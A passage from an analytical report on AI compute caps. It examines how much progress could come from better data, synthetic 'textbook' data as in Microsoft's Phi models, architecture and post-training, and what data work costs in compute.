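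A cap would also make some discoveries harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with compute may look unimpressive in a small trial, so researchers who can't run larger trials may discard it. This problem is worst for a lab that runs small trials before an enormous training run. Under a strict cap, the final run would be closer in size to the trials, and no one could use a method that only helps at 10^27 FLOP.

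In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) doubts that this effect inflates the companies' own estimates of progress by much. He guesses that they compare new methods with those of a few months earlier. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the improvement they measure would also appear with a fixed compute budget. If he is right, the leading companies have more improvements that don't depend on scale than the long historical comparisons imply. He calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

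### Weighing the two accounts

In its review, Epoch AI concludes that data quality and scale-dependence both play an important part in progress, but isn't sure that either explains the full rate. The rate itself is very uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025.

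The estimates vary this much because they come from comparing models that companies happened to release. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy to track long trends. Some of the statistical methods also assume that all labs have equally good software at the same time. This kind of data also makes it hard to separate the two explanations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which includes one of the estimates, had too few models across different levels of compute to test whether gains depend on scale.

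As evidence for the role of data, Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which gains from scale would have required. This is suggestive, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at answer time also improved over that period and could explain much of the improvement.

Data is therefore the largest measured source of efficiency in pretraining since 2019, but only at budgets far below any proposed cap. At 10^24 FLOP, the data multiplier is probably lower than 12 for the same amount of text, and the recipe multiplier is probably higher than 3.7. Nobody has published an experiment that shows whether the recipe multiplier overtakes the data multiplier as compute grows.

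The period may also be a poor guide to the present. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The record doesn't divide the improvement among compute, algorithms and data, so the split that Patel and Han measured may no longer apply at the frontier.

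### What 36 innovations took to develop

A developer under a compute cap can find an improvement only if it has enough compute to run the experiments. To estimate how much that takes, Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments that each original paper reported. The table lists all 36, with hardware converted to H100s at 1,000 trillion operations a second each. A dash means Barnett had no hardware figure.

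| Category | Innovation | What it does | FLOP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Relates tokens through attention | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| Architecture | RMSNorm | Rescales signals between layers | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| Architecture | SwiGLU | Improves the activation function | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.4 |
| Architecture | Rotary position embedding | Encodes word order | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1 |
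| Architecture | Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when generating text | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.2 |
| Architecture | Higher rotary base frequency | Allows longer inputs | 1.0 × 10^22 | – |
| Architecture | DeepSeekMoE | Uses only part of the model per token | 1.2 × 10^23 | – |
| Architecture | Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what attention stores | 1.6 × 10^23 | – |
| Data and tokenization | Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
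| Data and tokenization | SentencePiece | Splits raw text in any language | Negligible | – |
| Data and tokenization | Line-level deduplication | Removes repeated lines | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 |
| Data and tokenization | Annealing on high-quality data | Ends pretraining on the best text | 1.3 × 10^23 | – |
| Efficiency | Warp specialization | Divides work within a chip | Negligible | 0.005 |
| Efficiency | Memory-efficient attention | Needs less memory for long inputs | 2.0 × 10^18 | 0.12 |
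| Efficiency | Sequence parallelism and selective recomputation | Saves memory in large models | Negligible | 350 |
| Efficiency | FlashAttention | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Efficiency | 8-bit numerical formats | Stores numbers with fewer digits | 5.5 × 10^21 | – |
| Efficiency | LLM.int8() | Runs models on 8-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.2 |
| Efficiency | FP8-LM | Trains models on 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
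| Scaling laws | Chinchilla | Balances parameters and tokens | 1.1 × 10^23 | – |
| Scaling laws | Llama 3 scaling laws | Predicts results of larger runs | 6.6 × 10^22 | – |
| Scaling training | GPipe | Splits layers between chips | 1.9 × 10^21 | 16 |
| Scaling training | Tensor parallelism | Splits each layer between chips | 7.0 × 10^22 | 64 |
| Scaling training | ZeRO | Spreads stored values across chips | Negligible | 50 |
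| Scaling training | ZeRO-Offload | Moves work to ordinary processors | Negligible | 16 |
| Scaling training | PTD-P | Combines several kinds of splitting | Negligible | 480 |
| Scaling training | Breadth-first pipeline parallelism | Reorders work between chips | Negligible | 8 |
| Scaling training | Fully sharded data parallelism | Spreads the whole model across chips | Negligible | 80 |
| Scaling training | Context parallelism | Splits long inputs between chips | 9.7 × 10^20 | 400 |
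| Scaling training | Zero-bubble pipeline parallelism | Cuts the time chips sit idle | Negligible | 5 |
| Training | AdamW | Improves the optimiser | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.33 |
| Training | Fill-in-the-middle | Teaches a model to complete gaps | 6.6 × 10^22 | – |
| Training | Fill-in-the-middle, DeepSeek's test | Checks the same method | 8.6 × 10^22 | – |
| Training | Multi-token prediction | Predicts several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | – |
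| Training | Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's version | Adapts the same method | 1.7 × 10^23 | – |
| Training | Load balancing without an extra loss | Shares work evenly within the model | 2.8 × 10^21 | – |

Barnett concludes that even very restrictive caps would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. One such cap is the compute used to train GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP, and 18 of the 36 innovations fall below it. The other is a limit of eight H100s. "Half" needs a qualification here, because only 23 of the innovations have a hardware figure, and 14 of those fit within the limit. Of the 13 without a figure, ten used 10^22 FLOP or more.

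Every entry is below 10^24 FLOP, so the strictest proposed ceiling on training runs would not have prohibited any of the experiments. But some of the larger runs would have needed approval, because that proposal requires it for runs of 10^22 FLOP or more.

Only four of the innovations are in the data category, and two of those are ways of splitting text into tokens. Only the other two, deduplication and annealing, improve the choice of text. Good data work can also need as much compute as work on architecture. Annealing is among the entries that used the most compute. Its total covers all the experiments in the paper behind it, which introduced the DCLM dataset and compared many ways of building a training set. Eight H100s running at half speed would need about a year to repeat those experiments.

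The count is weak evidence of how much data matters. Each innovation counts once, whatever its effect, so a small change to the activation function has the same weight as the Transformer. Barnett leaves the size of each gain to future work. The catalogue also depends on what developers publish and cite. A lab can credit a named method it adopts from a paper, but much of its data work consists of small decisions about its own corpus, which produce no paper to cite.

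Across every category, Barnett also excluded post-training and the proprietary models of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and counted only the experiments reported in each original paper. Including failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would raise the totals. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cap that would have allowed every past innovation could therefore still constrain future ones.

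### Other ways to improve under a cap

Architecture is the most obvious alternative to data as a source of progress. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, which saves compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at a factor of two, but Forethought cites two later estimates, of about 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Either would exceed the factor of 4.7 that Mizrahi and colleagues measured for their data selection compared with unfiltered text. But many developers already use this design, as they do data filtering, so under a cap they could gain only from improvements they haven't yet made.

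Low-precision arithmetic would help under some caps but not others. A chip can typically perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer with a fixed number of chips could train a larger model in the same time. A cap on operations would remove that advantage, unless it gave 8-bit operations less weight. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes the low training cost of DeepSeek-V3, built under export controls, to low-precision arithmetic, mixture of experts and a more compact form of attention.

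New training methods, especially in reinforcement learning, could matter more than better data or synthetic data. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning.

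In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress remains when pretraining doesn't improve. Among openly available reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether this would hold for the leading companies. A limit on perplexity would also rule out better pretraining data, as well as more pretraining compute, so the estimate shows how much progress could come from post-training and answer-time computation alone.

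Part of the progress from reinforcement learning (RL) is due to data, because it depends on RL environments, but the gains also come from better training algorithms and the compute used for practice. The more developers rely on RL, the harder it is to separate a shift toward data from a shift toward new training methods. The strictest proposal would limit RL too, since it prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

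Developers can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's review estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length, gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. That is close to the entire multiplier Patel and Han found for six years of better data, though it was measured on different tests and comes with higher running costs. A cap on training runs wouldn't restrict this option, but a limit on chips would.

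## What do Microsoft's Phi models show about small budgets?

From 2023 on, Microsoft's researchers went beyond filtering existing text and had larger models write lessons and exercises to train the small Phi models. They reported scores that usually required models several times larger. Epoch AI cites the series as an example of how synthetic data can cut the compute needed for a given level of performance.

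### From eight chips to 1,920

Microsoft's reports give enough detail to calculate each model's training compute with C = 6ND, where D counts every token processed in training, including repeats. For phi-1, D is 51 billion tokens, although its dataset had only about 7 billion.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens read | Synthetic share | Hardware | Training FLOP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
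| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3B | 51B | At most a seventh | 8 A100s, 4 days | 4.0 × 10^20 | 50.6 | – |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3B | 150B | Over 80% | 1,500 A100-hours | 1.2 × 10^21 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| phi-2 | Late 2023 | 2.7B | 1.4T | Not given | 96 A100s, 14 days | 2.3 × 10^22 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8B | 3.3T | Not given | Not given | 7.5 × 10^22 | 58.5 | 68.8 |
| phi-3-small | April 2024 | 7B | 4.8T | Not given | Not given | 2.0 × 10^23 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
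| phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 14B | 4.8T | Not given | Not given | 4.0 × 10^23 | 62.2 | 78.0 |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14B | 10T | 55%, plus some code | 1,920 H100s, 21 days | 8.4 × 10^23 | 82.6 | 84.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | 14B | 16B more | All answers | Not given | 1.3 × 10^21 more | – | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision | March 2026 | 15B | 200B more | Not given | 240 B200s, 4 days | 1.8 × 10^22 more | – | – |

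HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Both scores are percentages. Microsoft changed its test settings between reports, so small differences between rows mean little. The models up to phi-4 are now outdated and matter here only as evidence about method. The hardware figure for phi-4 comes from a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). It is consistent with the formula if each chip ran at about a quarter of its rated speed.

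Training compute grew about 2,100-fold in the 18 months between phi-1 and phi-4. Scores rose with both compute and data, so comparing the models can't show how much each contributed.

Training phi-4 took 16% less compute than the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP. The same proposal would require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP, so every base model from phi-2 onward would have needed approval. Its limit on chips would have been a much bigger obstacle, because training phi-4 would have taken almost seven years on 16 H100s, the most allowed outside a monitored facility.

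### How Microsoft made the "textbooks"

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, read random samples of public code and found that much of it would teach a beginner very little. Many snippets depended on other files or only set parameters, and interesting algorithms were often buried in poorly documented functions. The researchers guessed that a language model would struggle with this material as a student would, so they built three datasets for phi-1: filtered code, textbooks and exercises.

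To filter the code, Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 Python samples for their educational value to someone learning basic coding. They then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and ran it over all 35 million samples. The filter kept about 6 billion of the 35 billion tokens.

GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks, which contain just under a billion tokens of explanation mixed with code. A model that gets the same request many times tends to produce the same few lessons, so the prompts varied the topic and the intended reader. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises from prompts that varied the function name. Each exercise describes a short function and gives a solution. Phi-1 trained on the filtered code and textbooks first, then on the exercises.

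Trials with a smaller, 350-million-parameter model show what each step added. When trained on unfiltered code, the model stopped improving at 12.2% on HumanEval, even after about 200 billion tokens. With filtered code, it reached 17.7% using less than 40% of the compute. Adding the textbooks raised its score to 20.1%, and adding the exercises raised it to 45%. Gunasekar and colleagues withheld some details of how they generated the data for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't replicate the method exactly.

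By the time of phi-4, Microsoft had about 50 kinds of synthetic dataset. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that begins with "seeds", passages from web pages, books and code that filters have picked for their reasoning content. A model turns each seed into an exercise, a discussion or a worked argument, then critiques and revises its draft. For some programming data, the model is instead given working code and writes a task that the code would solve. The researchers keep the pair only if code regenerated from the task closely matches the original.

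The researchers treated questions from websites and forums differently, by having a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or unclear if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the remaining questions, they used the majority answer as the solution.

All this depended on good human text. Small errors in a seed badly damaged the documents that models wrote from it, and questions written by people were much more effective than synthetic ones. The move to synthetic data therefore required more curation.

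### Similar compute, different data

The best evidence about data comes from comparing Phi models with each other, because they differ in fewer other ways. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the phi-1 approach from code to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text to train phi-1.5. They also trained a model of the same size and design on filtered web text and code, with no synthetic data.

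On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, phi-1.5 scored 40.2% and the web-only model under 3%. On HumanEval the scores were 34.1% and 17.2%. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two models tied at about 48%. (The report's table of training times leaves out the web-only model, so the two budgets may not match exactly.)

Meta's Llama-7B took about 36 times as much compute to train as phi-1.5. Llama-7B scored slightly lower on MMLU and far lower on GSM8K, but 8.6 points higher on HellaSwag. Phi-1.5's compute multiplier over Llama-7B was therefore more than 36 on some tests and much less on others.

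Phi-3-medium and phi-4 are also useful to compare, because both have 14 billion parameters and nearly the same architecture. Phi-4 was trained on about twice as many tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the extra tokens alone would remove only about 8% of the avoidable loss. Yet the score rose from 44.6% to 80.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 31.2% to 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

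Better pretraining data probably explains only part of this. Right after pretraining, phi-4 led its predecessor by 8.9 points on MATH and 3.0 on MMLU, in a comparison that used a different version of the tests. Much of the final improvement on MATH seems to have come from post-training, which also relied on synthetic data but used new training methods.

Abdin and colleagues (2024) also tested whether repeating synthetic text worked better than adding fresh web pages. With the number of training tokens fixed, models trained on the synthetic text 12 times did better on MMLU than models trained on it four times and on more web text. The final phi-4 was trained on its main synthetic datasets about 14 times. Chai and Xiong's measurements, in which repeated text lost half its value after four to ten passes, are compatible with this if a synthetic token is initially worth several web tokens.

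Finding the right data mixture took a lot of compute. Each trial trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a hundred times the compute used to train phi-1. Twenty such trials would use as much compute as training phi-4.

### Did phi-1 learn the test?

Phi-1's training exercises have the same format as HumanEval problems, and training on them raised the model's score on HumanEval from 29% to 50.6%. Some of that gain could have come from contamination, meaning that test questions, or close copies of them, had got into the training data. Gunasekar and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words and found four matches, all of them coincidental phrases. They then removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem in meaning and structure, which came to between 42,500 and 354,000 exercises depending on how strictly they defined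 resemblance, and retrained the model. The retrained models scored between 45.1% and 50.6%, still ahead of StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters that scored 41.5% with a helpful prompt.

So copied questions don't explain phi-1's score, but the same results show that its lead over StarCoder depended on familiar problems. By the narrowest definition of similarity, 71 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. Phi-1 solved 81.7% of those and StarCoder solved 57.7%. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 26.9% and StarCoder solved 29.0%. Under the three broader definitions, the two models were also within about two points of each other on the unfamiliar problems.

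A separate team also wrote 50 deliberately odd problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, but a gap of one percentage point on 50 problems is no real difference.

Phi-1 still matched StarCoder on unfamiliar problems with about 1/230 of the training compute. But this efficiency gain applies only to a narrow skill. Phi-1 specialises in Python, can use few of the less common software packages, and performs much worse when a prompt contains grammatical mistakes.

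For later models, Microsoft relied more on new or private tests. Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* reports that many public benchmarks may leak into training data, and that phi-2 also beat Mistral 7B and the smaller Llama 2 models on Microsoft's internal benchmarks. Phi-4 outscored much larger models on the American high-school mathematics contests of November 2024, which appeared after the team had collected its data. This result is good evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence of general ability, because competition mathematics is close to the material in phi-4's synthetic training data.

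### Facts, and what small models leave out

Phi models do worse at recalling facts than their other scores would suggest. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, phi-3-mini scored 64.0%, while Mistral 7B, which did worse on most other tests, scored 75.2%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, phi-4 scored only 3.0, while GPT-4o scored 39.4 and even phi-3-medium scored 7.6.

Abdin and colleagues (2024) reply that phi-4's SimpleQA score is misleading because they trained the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Before that training, phi-4 scored higher than Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size that got 5.4. This reasonably explains why phi-4 scored lower than phi-3, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between phi-4 and GPT-4o.

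The Phi models' small size partly explains their limited factual knowledge. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) concludes that a model with 3.8 billion parameters doesn't have room for many facts. To leave more capacity for reasoning, the team removed pages from the training data that gave details such as the results of football matches on a particular day. They suggested that users connect the model to a search engine.

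Synthetic text can also be less useful than ordinary web text for factual recall, even when it helps on other tasks. In one ablation, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text beat phi-3-medium on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. The gap shrank to 7.7 points when rewritten web pages made up half the synthetic text. For the final phi-4, Microsoft used more web text to improve the model's knowledge and accepted a slightly lower average score.

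The best data mixture may also change with model size. On some benchmarks, phi-3 improved much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion, which the Phi-3 Technical Report tentatively attributes to data that didn't suit the larger model. Even the strictest proposed ceiling would allow a model of about 91 billion parameters, far larger than any Phi model in the table.

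### Teachers from OpenAI

Microsoft made the Phi training data with some of the strongest models of the time. For phi-1, GPT-4 rated the code and GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks. GPT-4o was the teacher for phi-4, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the answers for the reasoning models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that textbook-style pipelines typically rely on frontier models. The table leaves out the teachers' compute, so it understates how much compute the Phi recipe took. Under a cap, developers could keep using existing teachers but might never get a much better one.

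The best reply to this objection is that phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on some tests. It scored 56.1% to GPT-4o's 50.6% on GPQA, and 80.4% to 74.6% on MATH. A student model can do this because its training text may be better than the teacher's typical answer. Majority votes remove many mistakes, tests catch code that doesn't work, and the seeds bring in knowledge from human authors.

But phi-4 beat GPT-4o on only two of the 13 tests in Microsoft's comparison. It scored 56.2 on PhiBench, while GPT-4o scored 72.4. Contamination was least likely on that test because the team wrote original questions for it. The team also used PhiBench to guide phi-4's development, which should have favoured phi-4 if anything.

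Phi-4 overtook its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA only late in post-training. After training on good example answers, it scored 47.3%, below GPT-4o. The team then searched for the tokens at which a solution's chance of being correct suddenly rose or fell, and trained phi-4 to prefer the better choice at those points. This raised the score to 53.6%, and a further round in which GPT-4o compared whole answers raised it to 56.1%. Part of phi-4's lead therefore came from a new way of choosing training examples, used after the work on textbooks was done.

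### A little more training, a lot more reasoning

The reasoning models of 2025 are the strongest evidence for putting effort into data instead of compute. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*) collected problems just beyond phi-4's ability. Where no verified answer existed, they used a strong model's most common answer as the reference and looked for questions on which weaker models often disagreed with it. O3-mini then wrote long worked solutions to about 1.4 million of the selected prompts.

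Training on these solutions took 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.16% of what phi-4 had already used. Accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks and by more than 25 on a programming one. It also rose by 30 to 60 points on planning and algorithmic problems that the team hadn't targeted.

A short phase of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems, using 32 H100s, raised the model's score on the AIME competition by more than 10 points. Even if every answer had been the maximum allowed length, this phase would have used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Both phases together would be under 2% of the strictest proposed ceiling for post-training.

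On AIME 2025, which appeared after the training data was final, the models performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1. Training Phi-4 and the extra training together took less than 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so a cap at 10^24 would have allowed them but not R1. The match is approximate, since Abdin and colleagues (2025) found that averages of five runs on AIME can differ by 5 to 10 points. Matching R1 also required o3-mini as a teacher, and it was a better teacher when they had it reason for longer.

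Microsoft used the same approach for images in 2026. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that reasons about text and pictures. Training took four days on 240 B200s, a newer generation of Nvidia chip, according to the model card, Microsoft's *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026). The model was trained on 200 billion tokens of text and images, while comparable models used more than a trillion, according to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision handling everyday vision-language tasks*.

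The same page lists 400 billion tokens for phi-4's own training, but the model's technical report gives ten trillion. The report gives 400 billion as the size of the synthetic datasets, so the page probably lists that figure by mistake. Using the smaller number in C = 6ND would underestimate phi-4's compute by a factor of 25.

### A check from Olmo 3

Outside Microsoft, the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). For models of equal size, that means a sixth of the training compute.

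Distillation was one part of Olmo 3's training, and Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. That factor is far below the 36 and 230 from phi-1.5 and phi-1. The phi models' rivals in 2023 used much less refined data than Olmo 3's rivals did, and phi-1 had to learn only one skill. For a broadly capable model competing with others that already use good data, a factor of a few is more realistic.

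### A small budget by choice

Microsoft wasn't short of compute. Its researchers kept the first models small to find out how small a capable model could be. Li and colleagues also mention the cost of training and running large models, their energy use, and the benefit of small models to researchers with few chips. The practical aim was clearer with phi-3, as phi-3-mini could run on an iPhone 14 in about 1.8 gigabytes of memory. Microsoft's *One year of Phi* presents the series as a way to give customers more choice among efficient models.

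These reasons to want a model that is cheap to run would exist without any limit on training, and they lead to new architectures as well as better data. Windows Central's *Microsoft's new 'flash' reasoning AI model ships with a hybrid architecture* reports that the Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning model answers up to ten times faster than its predecessor because of a new hybrid architecture.

The Phi series therefore supports the premise that developers can still improve their data under a cap, at least for reasoning and when a strong teacher model is available. It can't show that a compute shortage leads researchers to work more on data, because the team chose its small budgets and then increased them 2,100-fold while continuing its data work. In 2023, with plenty of chips and no cap in prospect, Li and colleagues already predicted that creating synthetic datasets would soon become "a central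 topic of research in AI".

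## What does synthetic data cost in compute, and where do its gains stop?

The training figures for the Phi models leave out the compute used by their teacher models. Data work also takes compute for scoring and filtering text and for running ablations. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, some of these uses would be trivial and others would take up most of the allowance.

### Writing a trillion tokens

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, compared with six for each token it trains on. Active parameters are the ones a model uses on each token. The table shows the compute needed to write a trillion tokens with teacher models of different sizes.

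| Teacher's active parameters | FLOP for a trillion tokens | Share of a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.3% |
| 8 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 2% |
| 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^22 | 7% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 14% |
| 400 billion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 80% |

These figures cover only the text the teacher generates. A teacher that rewrites a web page also has to process the original, which roughly doubles the compute if the two versions are equally long. Discarded drafts take as much compute as the ones the developer keeps.

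If the student reads each token once, generating the data takes N_T/(3N_S) times as much compute as training the student, where N_T and N_S are the active parameters of teacher and student. For the 91-billion-parameter model that a 10^24 cap allows, generating the entire training set with a 37-billion-parameter teacher would add 14% to training compute. A 400-billion-parameter teacher would add 147%.

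Developers can spend less compute on generating synthetic data by training on the same text more than once. In a joint article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model. Microsoft trained phi-4 on that data for about 14 passes. If Microsoft had generated new text for every pass, generation would have taken more than three times as much compute as pretraining.

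Training a teacher model can take far more compute than generating data with it. DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, over 50 times the compute it would use to write a trillion tokens. A developer who uses an existing teacher doesn't have to repeat that training, but under a 10^24 FLOP ceiling nobody could train a new teacher with that much compute.

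Generation also uses chips inefficiently, which matters if the cap is on hardware. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, present FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens that a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote from web pages. By the two-operations rule, the writing took 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which H100s running at half speed would perform in about 920 chip-hours. The job actually took 14,700. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting. (Reading the source pages explains part of the gap.)

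A developer could produce FinePhrase in 38 days with the 16 H100s that the strictest proposal would leave unmonitored. REWIRE, a dataset of 400 billion tokens rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, would take two and a half years on the same chips.

Some developers already generate synthetic data on a much larger scale. The data-curation company DatologyAI generated over eight trillion synthetic tokens for the American company Arcee's Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Maximilian Idahl's essay *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) estimates that this took over a million H100-hours. A training run that used those hours at half the chips' peak speed would perform 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the strictest proposed ceiling.

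### Filtering and testing

The compute needed for filtering depends on how much text the developer reads, most of which is discarded. In the earlier example, a developer picked the best 2% of a pool of 100 trillion tokens. A classifier with 100 million parameters would need 2 × 10^22 FLOP to score the whole pool, or 2% of a 10^24 cap. A model with eight billion parameters would need 1.6 × 10^24, more than the cap. Idahl wants developers to filter with larger and more discerning models. Under a tight limit on chips, they could use such models only on text that had already passed a less compute-intensive filter.

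Finding a good filter takes more compute than running it. To build FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages, its makers scored 15 trillion tokens with a small classifier trained on a larger model's ratings, as Gunasekar and colleagues did with phi-1's code. According to Idahl's essay, FineWeb-Edu's scoring and filtering took about 6,000 H100-hours, but the whole project, including all the experiments, took about 80,000. At half the chips' peak speed, the other 74,000 hours would yield 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13% of a 10^24 FLOP cap.

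A single ablation can take little compute. Niklaus and colleagues typically trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so 10^24 FLOP is enough for more than 6,000 such trials. But small trials can lead a developer to choose the wrong data mixture for a larger model. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models at Meta, using more than 100,000 GPU-hours. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites of web text in the training mixture fell from about 50% in their smaller trials to about 30% in the larger ones. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small trials and rose with scale.

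### Should data take 80% of the compute?

Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, recommends spending 80% or more of a project's compute on data. If better data has a compute multiplier of m, a developer who wants to match an ordinary training run can spend up to

1 − 1/m

of the original budget on data without exceeding it. Idahl derives multipliers of 6 to 9 from published projects, which put the break-even point at 83% to 89%. A share of 80% is slightly below that.

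The algebra is right, but break-even is a poor target because data work yields no net gain at that point. If a developer spends a share a of the compute budget on data, 1 − a is left for training. With a multiplier of m, the whole budget is then equivalent to m(1 − a) ordinary budgets. A multiplier of 6 with 80% of the budget spent on data gives only 1.2, while the same multiplier for 2% of the budget would give 5.9.

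The evidence from FineWeb-Edu suggests that large gains can take little compute. It used 80,000 H100-hours, which is 1.6% of a five-million-hour training run, a size Idahl considers representative of the frontier. Idahl infers from this low share that developers underinvest in data, but that follows only if using more compute on data would raise the multiplier a lot. If the multiplier grows as a power p of the compute used on data, the best share of total compute to use on data is p/(1 + p). A share of 80% is then best only when p is 4, which means that doubling the compute used on data would have to raise the multiplier 16-fold. If doubling it raised the multiplier by a fifth, the best share would be about 21%.

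Idahl's argument from reuse is stronger. Developers soon replace a model, but they can train several generations of models on a good dataset, which spreads the compute spent making it across all of them. A fixed cap might make reuse easier, because the best filter depends on the size of the training run, which would stop growing.

The multipliers depend heavily on which dataset is used as the baseline. One comes from DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025), which presents the rewriting method that the company built on for Arcee. A model with eight billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens of the BeyondWeb mixture to match the score it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a web dataset with little curation. That gives the multiplier of 7.7 that Idahl uses. Against Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset, the multiplier was only 2.7. If a developer already had data that good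 and spent 80% of the budget improving it, the result would be about the same as training on the original data with half the budget. DatologyAI sells data curation, and its multipliers leave out the compute used for rewriting.

The other figures have similar problems:

- FineWeb-Edu's multiplier of 7.9 comes from matching a baseline with 38 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, a stricter selection made with the same classifier scored 11.8, below the 13.8 of DCLM, another filtered web dataset.
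- Olmo 3's factor of 6 comes from a comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3, so it includes everything else that the two developers did differently.
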